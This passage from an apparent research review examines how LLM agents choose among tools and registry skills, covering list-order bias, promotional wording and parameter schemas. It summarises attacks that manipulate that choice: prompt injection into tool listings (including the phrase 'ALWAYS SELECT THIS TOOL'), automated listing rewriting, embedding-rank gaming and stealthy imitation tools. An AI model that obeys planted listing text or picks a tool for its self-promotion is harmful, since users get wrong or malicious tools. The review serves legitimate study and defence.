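| Li and colleagues | GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.7-Plus | 92–100% |

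The first two rows don't add up to 100% because they count only correct calls, and a model could call both tools or neither. Wang's main reported result is that a tool's share was about 72 points higher when it came first than when it came second, or roughly 86% against 14%.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 strongly favoured the second tool in Wang's trials but picked the first tool every time in Li and colleagues' order-placing task. The tasks and listings differed, and Li and colleagues turned off extended reasoning where they could, but neither study shows which difference matters. Both studies show that list order alone can almost decide Claude's choice, but the favoured position changed between them, so favouring the second slot is not a fixed trait of Claude.

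List order also affects agents that shop for products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects that differed between models and were hard to remove by changing the interface.

Position matters much less when the tools differ in a way that affects the task. In Wang's study, GPT-5.4-nano's gap was 72 points with identical listings, 47 with equivalent listings in different words, and 0 when one tool didn't cover the region or language the user needed. GPT-5.4-mini's gap was still 78 points with equivalent listings. Li and colleagues gave one of two email tools an extra field for copying in a second person. When the request didn't mention a copy, the models picked the first-listed tool in 81 to 100% of trials. When the request mentioned one, all five models picked the tool with the extra field in every valid trial, even when it came second.

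Two other experiments fit this pattern. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) used lists of 15 different tools with one right answer. Instruction-tuned models with at least 4 billion parameters were close to 100% accurate wherever the right tool appeared in the list. In *The Default Trap* (2026), agents on retail and airline tasks chose from a list of accounts. Reversing the list cut the share of choices that went to the usual default by 63 to 98 percentage points. But when the agents had an explicit priority to follow, they almost always followed it in both orders.

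So order works roughly like a tie-breaker, though models sometimes treat tools as interchangeable when they aren't. When the email tool with the copy field also called its address field `recipient_id`, three of the five models picked it in only 53 to 67% of the trials that required a copy. In a condition where the tool with too small a numerical limit also included sales language, GPT-5.4-nano's gap flipped to −71 points, in favour of the second slot.

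Li and colleagues also let two email tools differ in all four parts of the listing at once, which is closer to a real shortlist. Among the four models with precise estimates, being listed first multiplied a tool's odds of selection by 2 to 12, while using `to` instead of `recipient_id` multiplied them by 16 to 90. A tool lower in the list can therefore still be chosen if its other features favor it strongly enough, but ordinary differences in wording may not be enough.

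### When a search sets the order

The researchers in these experiments chose the order themselves, so first place carried no information about quality. In a registry it usually does, so a model that picks the first of several similar results is relying on the registry's ranking even if it ignores the score. A small difference in score can then produce a large difference in installs, because the order doesn't show how close the scores are.

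Downloads can then widen the lead. Suppose two equally relevant skills have 579 downloads each, and one of them happens to come first. If agents make 1,000 more installs and 86% go to the first skill, the totals become 1,439 and 719. Using the natural logarithm in the ClawHub formula from Saha and colleagues, the first skill now has an advantage of about 0.055 in its score. That is small, but it's enough to keep a skill ahead of an equal. (The example assumes that every install counts as a download and that all the agents behave like the GPT-5.4 models in Wang's study, which real ones won't.)

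*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) raises the same concern from an experiment in which agents chose songs from a list of 48. When the list was ordered by popularity, the effect of seeing a song's popularity could not be separated from the effect of its position. Position seemed to matter less for the agents than for people in an earlier experiment, but even a small effect could tip many agents towards whatever was on top early on.

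The effect of list order is hard to measure in a live search because the first result is often the best one. In *CITECHOICE*, Selvam and Ghosh (2026) come closest to separating position from quality, although they studied web pages rather than tools. Their GPT-5.4 agent answered 129 everyday questions by searching the web and citing pages it found. It cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at rank one and 42.8% of those that first appeared at rank five.

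Selvam and Ghosh then searched the saved conversations for pairs of pages that came from the same search and supported the same fact. They swapped the two pages' positions, kept everything else the same, and had the agent write its final answer again. Across 113 pairs, being listed above the other page raised a page's chance of being cited by only 7.9 points (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9), which wasn't significant after correction for the number of tests. In another 56 pairs, the effect was 0.0. Most of the original gap probably came from differences between the pages themselves.

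The citation test may still understate how much list order affects tool choice. An answer typically cited six different pages, so a page could be cited without beating its rival, but an agent that needs a calendar skill will usually install only one.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found much larger effects of order when models had to search for an answer. The first page of results always held the same documents, but the test swapped the positions of the one supporting the right answer and the one supporting a wrong answer. In nine of ten models, the swap changed how often the model adopted a given answer by 7.6 to 66 points. When the models received all five documents in full at the start, only one of the ten showed a detectable effect.

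The two conditions weren't equally difficult, so the comparison is rough. Still, a likely explanation is that a searching agent has to decide which results to open and when to stop, so it can choose an early result before reading the others. Selvam and Ghosh changed the order only after the search was over, which would have hidden any such effect. Choosing from a registry partly resembles both situations, because the agent sees all the summaries together but has to make further requests to learn more about any tool.

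No published experiment seems to have swapped the positions of equally suitable tools in a registry's real search results, or swapped their scores while keeping the order.

### Is an even split the right ideal?

Blankenstein and colleagues count any departure from an even split as bias, but that standard is hard to defend from the user's point of view when the tools really are equal. If five weather services give the same forecast at the same price and speed, an agent that always uses the same one does the user no harm. It may even be better, since the user has fewer accounts to manage and the agent behaves more predictably.

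The stronger case for an even split concerns providers. Many charge per API request, so a model's preference affects their revenue even when it has no basis in quality. Blankenstein and colleagues found that models picked some APIs ten times as often as equivalent ones. They estimate that at least $270,000 a month is at stake on RapidAPI, based on 9 billion requests at $0.00003 each, although nobody knows how many of those requests come from agents. They also argue that providers will lose trust in marketplaces if arbitrary preferences decide who gets the traffic, and that a model swayed by superficial wording is easier to manipulate.

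They add that a fixed preference could leave users with a slower or less accurate service. In that case the tools differ in quality, and an even split isn't ideal either, because it sends a fifth of the requests to the worst of the five. If a model's preference is unrelated to quality, both policies do the same harm on average but spread it differently. With an even split, everyone gets the bad service some of the time, while a fixed preference carries a one-in-five chance that everyone gets it all of the time. That risk is more worrying when many models share the same preferences, as most of these seven did.

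It's also unclear how equal the APIs were, because the researchers grouped them by their listings and didn't compare the accuracy or speed of their answers. When a model can't test the tools, it's sensible to choose the one whose description best matches the request, but doing so raises the measured bias as much as an arbitrary preference would. Blankenstein and colleagues propose filtering out unsuitable tools and then choosing at random, which would remove both kinds of preference.

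An even split can also be misleading, because an agent that always picks the first of two products without comparing them will choose each half the time if each is listed first equally often. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) make this point about shopping agents in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, and measure how much extra the agent will pay instead of how often it picks each product. They showed models two matched products and raised the price of one until the model picked it only half the time.

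When prices were equal, every model nearly always chose the first-listed product. For the models that responded to price, first place was worth at most 3.2% of the product's price, so it did little more than break ties. It was worth 14% to GPT-4o mini and more than 80% to Nova Micro and Llama-3.1-8B, which both barely reacted to price. This measure is more useful to a user than distance from an even split, because it shows how much the habit could cost. An equivalent test for tools would make the first-listed tool gradually slower, more expensive or less reliable, state this in its listing, and record when the model switches to the second.

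## How the wording of a listing changes its rank and its selection

A provider has little control over where its tool ranks in a search, but it writes the tool's description. Small changes to that text can raise the tool's rank and lead a model to choose it over an identical rival. Some of the largest effects come from claims the model cannot check.

### Adding one sentence

Faghih and colleagues tested this with 258 requests from the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of how well models call tools. Each request comes with one suitable tool. The researchers added a copy of that tool with the same inputs and an edited description, and numbered the two names 1 and 2. They ran each request with the tools in both orders, so that neither version gained from its place in the list.

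The model could call both the original tool and the edited one. A tool counted as used if the model called it at least once with correct arguments and never with wrong ones. For each model, the table shows the number of times the edited tool was used divided by the number of times the original was used.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Says the tool is the most effective and should be called whenever possible | 7.48 | 7.84 |
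| Says only that it is the most effective | 4.41 | 3.19 |
| Says only that it should be called whenever possible | 3.02 | 1.96 |
| Says it is actively maintained | 4.28 | 1.76 |
| Says Google developed it | 1.43 | 0.99 |
| Longer description | 1.32 | 1.01 |
| Shorter description | 1.02 | 0.93 |
| Usage example | 1.13 | 1.60 |
| Professional tone | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Casual tone | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| Translation into a second language | 1.01 | 0.94 |
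| Six edits together | 12.19 | 11.22 |

With the sentence in the first row, GPT-4.1 used the edited tool in 78.3% of trials and the original in 10.5%. These figures understate the change because GPT-4.1 often called both tools. It used at least one of them correctly in 78.9% of trials, so by subtraction it used the original alone in about 1%. The sentence almost completely overrode the effect of list order, since half of the trials listed the original first, the position GPT-4.1 strongly favours when the descriptions are the same.

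The sentence didn't help GPT-4.1 do the task. It answered 81.0% of the requests correctly when the two descriptions were identical, slightly more than with the edit.

Claims about maintenance made GPT-4.1 more likely to choose a function, although they don't describe what the function does. "This function is maintained" gave a ratio of 4.80, while "This function is contributed to" gave 1.18. Neither sentence affected Qwen2.5-7B's choices.

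Mentioning well-known names had less effect. These edits claimed that companies such as Google or Microsoft had developed or trusted the tool, or that people such as Bill Gates recommended it. The ratios for GPT-4.1 ranged from 1.09 to 1.44, about the same as for claims about user numbers and GitHub stars, and the edits barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's choices. Adding a usage example affected GPT-4.1 much less than the word "maintained" alone, even though the example tells the model how to call the tool.

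Faghih and colleagues then tested the edits against each other across ten models, using 1,316 trials for each pairing. On average, the models used a tool with the assertive sentence in 81.8% of trials and the unedited original in 7.3%. Seven of the ten were small open models, and all ten date from 2025 or earlier.

The reasoning model o4-mini was the most sensitive to the assertive sentence. It used the edited tool in 87.2% of trials and the original in none, so reasoning before choosing did not protect it here. It also selected a tool described as "Trusted by OpenAI" more often, by 76.0% to 8.8%, a far larger gap than GPT-4.1's.

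More promotion isn't always better, though. The version with six edits contained the same assertive sentence, but o4-mini used that version only slightly more often than the original, by 45.4% to 37.8%. Perhaps the number of claims made the model less likely to use it, or the assertive sentence had less effect in a longer text, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Raising a skill in the search results

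In all of these trials, the model was given both tools. In a registry, a tool first has to reach the shortlist, and wording also affects whether it does. Saha and colleagues tested this effect in spring 2026 with 100 real ClawHub skills, 20 from each of five categories, including email and travel.

The researchers used an automatic search to find a short piece of text that, when added to each SKILL.md, would bring the file closer in meaning to a one-word query such as "email". The added text was about 20 tokens long, roughly 1% of an average file, and could look like a string of loosely related words. The skill's code stayed the same. They then ranked each edited skill against the 20 skills in its category by embedding similarity.

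| Embedding model | Edits that raised the score | Average change in score | Edited skills in the top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 86.1% | +16.4% | 80.0% |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 53.5% | +1.2% | 58.4% |
| bge-small-en-v1.5 | 44.6% | +1.0% | 52.5% |

Each ranking has about 20 skills, so a skill placed at random would reach the top ten about half the time. The 80% for OpenAI's model is well above that, and the average edited skill rose by 6.7 places. The results for the two bge models are close to chance.

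ClawHub uses OpenAI's model, so the strong result applies to that registry. But text tuned to OpenAI's model raised the score in only about 23% of cases when the researchers tested it on the bge models, so a registry that switched to another embedding model might undo much of the gain. The queries were also single words. An agent may search for something longer, such as "move Outlook meetings", and text tuned to one word might help less there.

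Downloads can offset a better match in wording. Saha and colleagues repeated the comparison with their model of ClawHub's full score, which adds 0.08 × log(1 + downloads), and gave each edited skill the registry's average of 579 downloads. The edited skills beat the baseline in 74.1% of cases.

Another test used the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, with an edited version that started from zero downloads. The edited version won in 94% of cases at launch and in 40% an hour later, probably because the other skills had gained some downloads by then.

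### What the added text is worth in downloads

The same formula can be used to calculate how many downloads would raise the score as much as a given gain in similarity. The average gain of 16.4% is relative to the starting similarity, so the calculation requires assuming a starting similarity for the skill.

Suppose a skill has a similarity of 0.40 and 579 downloads. The added text raises the similarity by 0.164 × 0.40, or about 0.066. To gain as much from popularity, the skill would have to multiply its downloads (plus one) by e^(0.066/0.08), or about 2.27, which takes roughly 740 more downloads. The table gives the result for three starting points and for both possible bases of the logarithm.

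| Starting similarity | Gain from the text | Extra downloads, natural logarithm | Extra downloads, base 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.049 | 490 | 1,810 |
| 0.40 | 0.066 | 740 | 3,250 |
| 0.50 | 0.082 | 1,040 | 5,560 |

These figures depend heavily on how many downloads the skill already has. With a similarity of 0.40 and the natural logarithm, a skill with no downloads could match the effect of the text by gaining one or two, while a skill with 20,000 would need about 25,400 more. If ClawHub's cap on the popularity bonus is low, a very popular skill might not be able to match that effect through downloads.

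A gain of 0.066 is enough to reorder close competitors, but it is only about a twentieth of the 1.4-point lead that Zhang saw for a skill whose name matched the query. A provider who wants to rank well would probably benefit much more from choosing a name that people search for than from tuning the text of the file.

### Reworded skills on a shortlist

Once a skill is on the shortlist, a sentence aimed at the model can make the model more likely to choose it. Saha and colleagues paired each of the 100 skills with a copy that had one extra sentence in its description. The sentence claimed that the skill was superior or recently updated, vouched for its security, or told the agent to choose it. They tested each combination of skill and sentence with five requests, for a total of 2,000 trials per model.

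The agent could inspect both descriptions and load the skills' full text before choosing. Across GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-235B, it chose the copy with the extra sentence in 77.6% of trials. Added sentences that claimed quality or told the agent to choose the skill worked best. All four models chose the copies with an extra sentence more than half the time, so the effect isn't limited to the older and smaller models that Faghih and colleagues mostly tested.

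The size of the effect is less certain. The edited copy also has "-pro" added to its name in the published examples, and it comes first in the only one that shows the candidate list. Saha and colleagues don't mention swapping the order. Some models pick the first of two nearly identical tools more than 80% of the time, so the added sentence may account for only part of the 77.6%. Faghih and colleagues ran every pair in both orders, so their results are better evidence about wording.

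### Letting a model write the listing

People wrote the sentences in these selection tests, but other researchers have automated the writing, which shows how far a determined provider or attacker could promote a listing by rewording it. In *ToolTweak*, Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) had a language model rewrite a tool's name and description over ten rounds, using the tool's share of the choices as feedback.

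They used the ten tasks from *BIASBUSTERS*, each with five interchangeable APIs, so an average API would get about 20% of the choices. They shuffled the list order. For comparison, they also added the same promotional text, based on Faghih and colleagues' combined edit, to every description they tested.

| Model | Original listing | Automatic rewriting | Fixed promotional text |
|---|---|---|---|
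| DeepSeek Chat | 20.2% | 81.6% | 68.7% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.0% | 73.6% | 76.4% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 19.9% | 50.7% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 18.9% | 48.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 19.9% | 45.9% | 61.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8% | 34.0% | 38.1% |

Automatic rewriting reached 81.6% on DeepSeek, but the fixed text did better on the other five models. The fixed text averaged 65%, against 56% for automatic rewriting. The rewriting figures are also the best of ten rounds, so they probably include some luck. A provider can therefore gain a large advantage with a few stock sentences and no optimisation.

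Rewriting has the advantage of adapting to a particular model, and most of its gain came in the first two rounds. It reached a selection rate of about 80% with access to users' requests and rival listings, and about 60% without either. Listings that one model wrote often worked on another. DeepSeek chose tools with rewritten listings about 60% of the time, whichever model had written them, while Gemini and Llama typically chose them 20 to 40% of the time. In a few cases, the Gemini model doing the rewriting failed to raise its tool's share and started copying competitors' names, which the software rejected.

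Sneh and colleagues also found that two identical tools had very different selection rates when one name ended in 1 and the other in 2. This may be because the numbers look like a ranking. Faghih and colleagues numbered their tools the same way, so the 1 may have contributed to the strong preference they found for the first tool when descriptions were identical.

Li and colleagues found that names had less effect than parameters, but possibly none of the name changes they tested implied a rank. They point out that an agent's host program joins the server's name and the tool's name into one field. A provider can therefore influence the choice through either name.

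### Getting shortlisted and getting picked

A listing has to reach the shortlist and then be chosen by the model, and the same words don't necessarily achieve both. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) targets both steps. Prompt injection means planting instructions in text that a model will read as part of its work. The attack aims to add a single malicious listing to a catalogue and have agents choose it for one kind of task, however the user phrases the request.

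The attacker in this scenario couldn't see the catalogue, the search model or the agent's model, and developed the text using substitutes. Shi and colleagues tested the attack on catalogues of 199 and 9,650 tools, with a shortlist of five. In the smaller catalogue, the malicious tool always reached the shortlist, and GPT-4o picked it for 96.4% of requests. In the larger one, it reached the shortlist for 95.1% of requests, and GPT-4o picked it for 85.1%. Claude 3 Haiku was the most resistant of the eight models overall, but still picked the malicious tool for about 80% of requests in both catalogues.

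Without the malicious tool, GPT-4o had chosen correctly for at least 98% of the requests in both catalogues, but this accuracy didn't protect it from a listing written to get selected.

One part of the malicious description targeted the search and another targeted the model. Shi and colleagues tested each part separately on one task with GPT-4o. The percentages are shares of all requests.

| Text in the description | On the shortlist | Picked by GPT-4o |
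|---|---|---|
| Part aimed at the search | 100% | 5% |
| Part aimed at the model | 65% | 63% |
| Both parts | 100% | 99% |

In the first row, the malicious tool matched the request closely enough to reach the shortlist every time, yet GPT-4o nearly always chose another tool. This is good evidence that models do more than follow the search ranking. In the second row, when the text aimed at the model reached the shortlist, GPT-4o picked that tool almost every time. The model still made its own choice, but it based that choice on text an attacker had written to influence it.

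### Descriptions that look ordinary

Many of these edits would look odd to a careful person. Dai, Sun and Tao (2026) report in *Spoofing the Toolbox* that Shi and colleagues' method produces phrases such as "ALWAYS SELECT THIS TOOL". In October 2026, Dai and colleagues published a method for writing descriptions that read normally but still lead an agent to choose an imitation over the genuine tool.

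They developed the descriptions with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent's model and tested them on lists of 10 and 20 tools. One set of tools came from real MCP platforms and the other from the benchmark Shi and colleagues used for their smaller catalogue.

| Test | Real MCP tools | Benchmark tools |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, 10 tools | 88.7% | 87.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, 20 tools | 80.1% | 80.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.1% | 90.1% |
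| Qwen3.8-27B | 75.2% | 75.2% |

The figures for GPT-5 are high even though the method never used that model while writing the descriptions. Across four models not used in the writing, the imitation won an average of 81.9% of trials, compared with 67.7% for Shi and colleagues' method in the same test.

The baseline for these percentages is about 50%, rather than the 20% in *ToolTweak*, because most tools on each list did some other job and an agent would be guessing between the genuine tool and the imitation. In a harder test, three genuine tools could answer the request, so an agent that guessed would pick the imitation a quarter of the time. The agent chose it in 75.9% of trials.

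Dai and colleagues also asked people to rank six descriptions from most suspicious (1) to least suspicious (6). The average rank was 4.03 for the genuine description, 4.00 for the new method's description and 2.68 for the one from Shi and colleagues' method. Asking users to read a tool's description before they approve it would probably catch crude instructions, but it offers little protection against descriptions like the new method's.

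### Better descriptions without false claims

Honest providers can also gain from rewording a listing. In *From Docs to Descriptions*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) collected ten groups of real MCP servers, each with five servers that did the same job. They rewrote one server's description in each group and left the other four unchanged. In the new description, they explained what each tool did and when to use it, corrected errors about the parameters, listed return values and side effects, and removed clutter. They also replaced the tools' names with random identifiers.

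GPT-4o mini chose the rewritten server for 72% of 1,000 requests, compared with the 20% expected from an even split. Its share ranged from 65% for location services to 81% for file systems. The share was highest for very short requests (78%) and lower for detailed ones (68%), perhaps because a detailed request is easier to match to a poorly described tool.

In a separate test, Wang and colleagues varied one quality of a tool's description at a time. Clearly stating the tool's purpose and when to call it raised its selection rate by 11.6 percentage points. Accuracy added 8.8 points, completeness 5.9 and conciseness 1.5. For detailed requests, completeness added 8.3 points.

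Competing listings were often flawed. Of the 10,831 servers examined, about 73% had a problem with repeated tool names, 3,449 gave a wrong meaning for a parameter, and 3,093 didn't describe what a tool returned. Fixing these problems makes a tool easier to use as well as more likely to be chosen. Ease of use is a much better reason for a model to prefer a tool than the word "maintained" in its listing.

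However, the 72% doesn't show that GPT-4o mini could identify accurate descriptions. It had no access to the servers' code, so it couldn't directly check the claims. An equally clear and detailed description with false claims might have been chosen just as often. The test also used only one model, from 2024, and Wang and colleagues don't mention varying the list order.

### Why promotional words in existing listings seem to matter little

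Two studies seem to disagree about whether promotional wording affects selection. Blankenstein and colleagues counted positive or promotional words, such as "efficient" and "robust", in the listings of their 50 APIs. The count's correlation with selection was only 0.13 for GPT-4.1 mini and 0.09 for both Gemini and Qwen, and none was statistically significant. But when Sneh and colleagues added a few promotional sentences to listings for the same ten tasks, average selection rates rose from about 20% to between 38% and 90%.

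The small sample may explain part of the difference. With 50 APIs, a measured correlation of 0.1 is compatible with a true value from about −0.2 to 0.4. The study therefore found no clear effect of promotional words, but it couldn't rule out a moderate one.

The added sentences also make much stronger claims than the words in the count. Faghih and colleagues' most effective sentence compares a tool with its rivals and gives the model an instruction, while "robust" does neither. A word count can also miss promotion that has no obvious promotional adjective, such as "Vouched for by well-known software architects", one of the phrases Wang tests.

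Existing listings differ in many ways at once. An API with "efficient" in its description may also have a confusing parameter that makes models less likely to choose it, which would hide any benefit from the word. An experiment that adds a sentence to one listing and keeps everything else the same avoids this problem. When Blankenstein and colleagues scrambled or swapped descriptions, the models' choices also changed substantially.

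Promotional wording may also lose its advantage when rivals use it. In Faghih and colleagues' ten-model test, models chose a tool with the assertive sentence over one with an unedited description by 81.8% to 7.3%. Against a version with six edits, including the same sentence, the split was nearly even, at 36.8% to 38.3%. If every provider in a catalogue added such a sentence, counting promotional words would barely help predict which tools models choose, but a provider that left it out could still lose most of its usage.

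## Whether models pick the tool that fits the task

A promotional sentence that sways the model matters little to the user when two tools are equally good, but it harms them when the promoted tool can't do the job. Wang tested both situations in *Advertising to Agents*, using pairs of listings with controlled differences.

### Praise and checkable facts

In each trial, the model received one request and two listings and had to call exactly one tool. Both descriptions contained the same statement of what the tool does, plus neutral filler to even out the length. Wang then added praise, a checkable specification or both to one description. For a weather tool, the specification gave the forecast's update frequency and "Forecast grid resolution 9 km". Wang used a script to confirm that the praise contained no numbers, units or words about capabilities, so it couldn't help the model judge fit.

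The main study used two small OpenAI models. GPT-5.4-nano ran 11 kinds of task, such as weather, email and web search, and GPT-5.4-mini ran three of them because of budget limits. Every pair of tools appeared in both orders. The table shows how many percentage points the edited tool gained from each addition.

| Added to one listing | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | +31 | +39 |
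| Popularity with developers | +18 | +16 |
| Endorsement by experts | +7 | +24 |
| Promised outcome ("Leave your users delighted") | +6 | +4 |
| All four kinds of praise | +44 | +43 |
| Checkable specification, no praise | +28 | +40 |

All four kinds together raised the tool's share from 53% to 96% with nano and from 47% to 90% with mini.

A specification did no better than a single superlative. The difference was −3.2 points for nano (95% interval −9.1 to 2.7) and 0.4 for mini (−10.6 to 10.8), so mini could still have a moderate preference either way. It's debatable how bad this is, since the requests didn't call for a 9 km grid and the model couldn't check either statement. But a user could later find out that a specification was false, which is hard to do with "world-class", and the models showed no clear preference for the claim that could be checked.

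Wang held back three more kinds of task until the analysis was fixed. On those tasks, the full set of praise still produced a gain of 35 points with nano and 31 with mini. No single kind of praise had a statistically significant effect, but the test was too small to reliably detect effects below 16 to 26 points. All of these results are provisional because two raters had not yet checked whether any praise phrase made a factual claim.

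In an earlier exploratory study, Wang compared sales copy with neutral descriptions on five models. The models chose the tool with sales copy in 68% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 95% (DeepSeek-V3) of trials. These figures probably overstate the effect of praise, because the sales copy was also longer and contained words like "fastest", and the test used tasks that had shown large effects before. When Wang added one kind of praise at a time, Claude's choices changed by at most 3 percentage points. Adding invented statistics and endorsements to the sales copy made almost no difference overall (−2 points), although three of the four models in that test already chose the sales copy nearly every time.

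### When the praised tool can't do the job

Suppose a user asks an agent to send a newsletter to all 120 subscribers in one message. One email tool accepts at most 3 recipients per message and the other at most 500. Both descriptions state the limit in the same format. Wang added praise to the description of the 3-recipient tool, including "The smart choice for great outcomes", and left the other plain.

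GPT-5.4-nano chose the 500-recipient tool in all 40 trials without the praise. With the praise, it chose the 3-recipient tool in 20% of trials, and in 30% when Wang reused the same listings in another part of the study. Wang tested GPT-5.4-mini only in that later part, and it chose correctly every time.

Email was one of the milder cases. The next table shows how often each model picked the tool whose limit was too small, first without praise and then with all four kinds of praise.

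| What the task needs | Praised tool's limit | Other tool's limit | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 300 MB file | 5 MB | 2 GB | 50% → 80% | not tested |
| 15 web sources | 5 results | 20 results | 8% → 68% | 0% → 43% |
| A 5-minute program run | 10 seconds | 30 minutes | 8% → 50% | 0% → 0% |
| 40 meeting attendees | 5 | 100 | 5% → 35% | 0% → 0% |
| 120 email recipients | 3 | 500 | 0% → 20% | not tested |
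| 250,000 rows of data | 1,000 | 10 million | 3% → 13% | 0% → 0% |

The sealed tasks included the program run and the data analysis. On the other four, praise raised nano's rate of wrong picks from 16% to 51%, and a superlative alone raised it to 39%.

Praise had no such effect when the tool covered the wrong region or language. When asked for a forecast in Nairobi, for example, neither model ever picked a tool limited to the United States, however much praise its listing contained. The same was true of all eight tasks of this kind.

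Nano can usually compare numbers, since it chose correctly in 84% of trials without praise, although it did no better than chance on file size. A plausible explanation for its trouble with them is that an outright mismatch settles the choice, while praise can outweigh a numerical shortfall. Wang suggests that units and margins also matter. The file task mixed megabytes with gigabytes, and in the web search task the weaker tool fell only 10 results short. The calendar task doesn't fit this very well, because its limits were far apart and in the same unit as the request, yet nano still chose wrongly in 35% of trials. Six tasks are too few to establish the cause.

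Wang split the results by type of limit only after seeing the data. The hypothesis fixed in advance was that praise would increase picks of incapable tools in general. The rule for testing it was that at least two single kinds of praise had to work as well as the full set. Mini met this rule on the main tasks but not on the sealed tasks, because it never chose the weaker tool there. Nano met it only on the sealed tasks.

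In the exploratory study, the models' choices also depended on the type of limit. When a request called for broad search coverage and the promoted tool returned 5 results instead of 10, DeepSeek-V3 picked it in 98% of trials, o4-mini in 75%, GPT-5.4-mini in 100% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 28%. That is a much smaller mistake than the newsletter one, because five results might have been enough. Only Claude picked a promoted tool with the wrong coverage, in 18% of trials.

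Praise also helped little when a tool requested too much access. A weather tool that requested the user's contacts and exact location gained at most about 3 points from praise. However, the prompt stated explicitly that the task needed no personal data, so the mismatch was easier to spot than in the newsletter case, where the model had to infer which limit mattered.

Real providers wouldn't leave the praise to the weaker tool. Wang shows why with a simple model in which praise multiplies a tool's odds of being picked by κ, which was about 23 for nano and 10 for mini. If N equally capable tools all use praise, each gets 1/N of the traffic. A provider that stops using it while the others continue gets only 1 / (κ(N − 1) + 1). With two tools and a κ of 23, its share would fall from 50% to about 4%. The most that praise is worth to a provider, as a fraction of its equal share, is therefore:

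maximum cost = (κ − 1)(N − 1) / (κ(N − 1) + 1)

For nano and two tools this comes to 0.92, so a provider would give up nearly all the value of its traffic to keep the praise. If every provider pays for praise, however, none of them gains from it. The capable tool's limit might then decide the choice again, but Wang didn't run the newsletter test with both tools praised.

### How parameters affect the choice

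A model can also judge fit from the parameter schema, which varies a lot even between tools that do the same thing. In a collection of metadata from five MCP registries, Li and colleagues found 169 tools named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of parameters.

They tested how such differences affect selection on five tasks: sending an email, getting the weather, placing an order, and creating an issue (a bug report or task) or a pull request (a proposed code change) on GitHub. For each task, they wrote two versions of the server name, tool name, description and parameter schema. For the names and schema, one version was common in the registries and the other less common. One description was brief, and the other was fuller and explained the parameters. Each comparison changed only one of these four parts, and every tool in it could do the job. Five models chose among two, three or five tools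 for 50 requests per task, with extended reasoning off or at its minimum, and none of the tools were run.

Since models also respond to list order, Li and colleagues needed to separate that from the effect of the edit. They used a conditional logit model, a standard formula for choices among a set of options:

probability of picking tool i = e^(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / [e^(βx₁ + γ₁) + … + e^(βx_m + γ_m)]

Here m is the number of tools, and x is 1 for a tool with the common (or fuller) version and 0 for the others. β measures how strongly the model favours that version, and γ measures how strongly it favours each place in the list compared with the last. The tools are otherwise identical, so their other features add the same amount to every exponent and cancel out.

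A model is e^β times as likely to pick a tool with the common version as a rival in an equally favoured position. For the parameters of the email tool, GPT-5.4 mini had a β of 4.13, which gives a multiplier of 62. If one of three tools has the common parameters and order has no effect, the formula gives that tool 62 / (62 + 1 + 1), or 97% of the choices. For the fuller description, β was 1.37, which gives a multiplier of 3.9 and a share of 66%, compared with 33% if the model had no preference.

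The formula works poorly when a model always chooses the same way. If the model always picks the common version, no finite β fits the data. If it always picks the first tool, β comes out near zero, which may hide a preference that would show if order influenced the model less. This happened quite often with two tools.

The table summarises the results for three tools across all models and tasks. An estimate counts as clear if its 95% interval excludes zero. The multiplier is the median of the clear estimates, ignoring their direction.

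| Part changed | Clear estimates | Of these, favouring the common or fuller version | Median odds multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter schema | 23 of 28 | 22 | 46 |
| Description | 21 of 30 | 21 | 5.6 |
| Server name | 19 of 29 | 17 | 4.4 |
| Tool name | 6 of 29 | 6 | 2.3 |

Parameters had the largest effect, although developers write them mainly to specify how to call a tool. Several further tests suggest that the models were checking whether the inputs matched the request, rather than preferring common parameters just because they were familiar.

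Renaming the address field from `to` to `recipient_id` cut a tool's share of the choices to between 1 and 10%. Renaming it to `receiver` left the share at 35 to 51%, although that word didn't appear in the requests either. This supports the earlier explanation that `recipient_id` sounds like an account number. When Li and colleagues gave the fields of both tools the same short explanations, the share of the tool with `to` fell from at least 90% to between 50 and 60%.

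The models' choice of tool also depended on how the user wrote the request. Some pull request tools take the repository and its owner as two fields, while others take a single path such as `cedar-labs/web-dashboard`. All five models preferred the two-field tool when the user gave the two names separately. When the user wrote them as a single path, that preference weakened in every model, and Qwen3.7-Plus switched to the one-field tool. A fixed preference for common schemas would not explain this change.

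Some of the preference for separate fields is also sensible. For GitHub issues, the models picked tools with separate fields in 93 to 100% of trials. The alternative took a single bundle of data, and neither its schema nor its brief description specified what to put in the bundle. In the ordering task, the bundle's schema listed its contents, and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear preference against it.

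The clearest test of fit was the request to copy in a second person, which only one tool could do. All five models picked that tool until its address field was renamed `recipient_id`. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro then often chose the other tool, which couldn't do the task. They judged the tools badly, but this doesn't show that they ignored the schema, because the new field name made the capable tool seem unsuitable.

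Fuller descriptions had a less stable effect. In the email task, a fuller description made GPT-5.4 mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro more likely to choose a tool when most of its rivals had brief ones. When most tools had fuller descriptions, the advantage disappeared or reversed. With three tools, Gemini's β fell from 3.50 to −1.83. If the extra explanation only helped the model see that a tool was suitable, it should have helped in both cases, so part of the benefit may come from standing out.

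### Two answers on which part of a listing matters most

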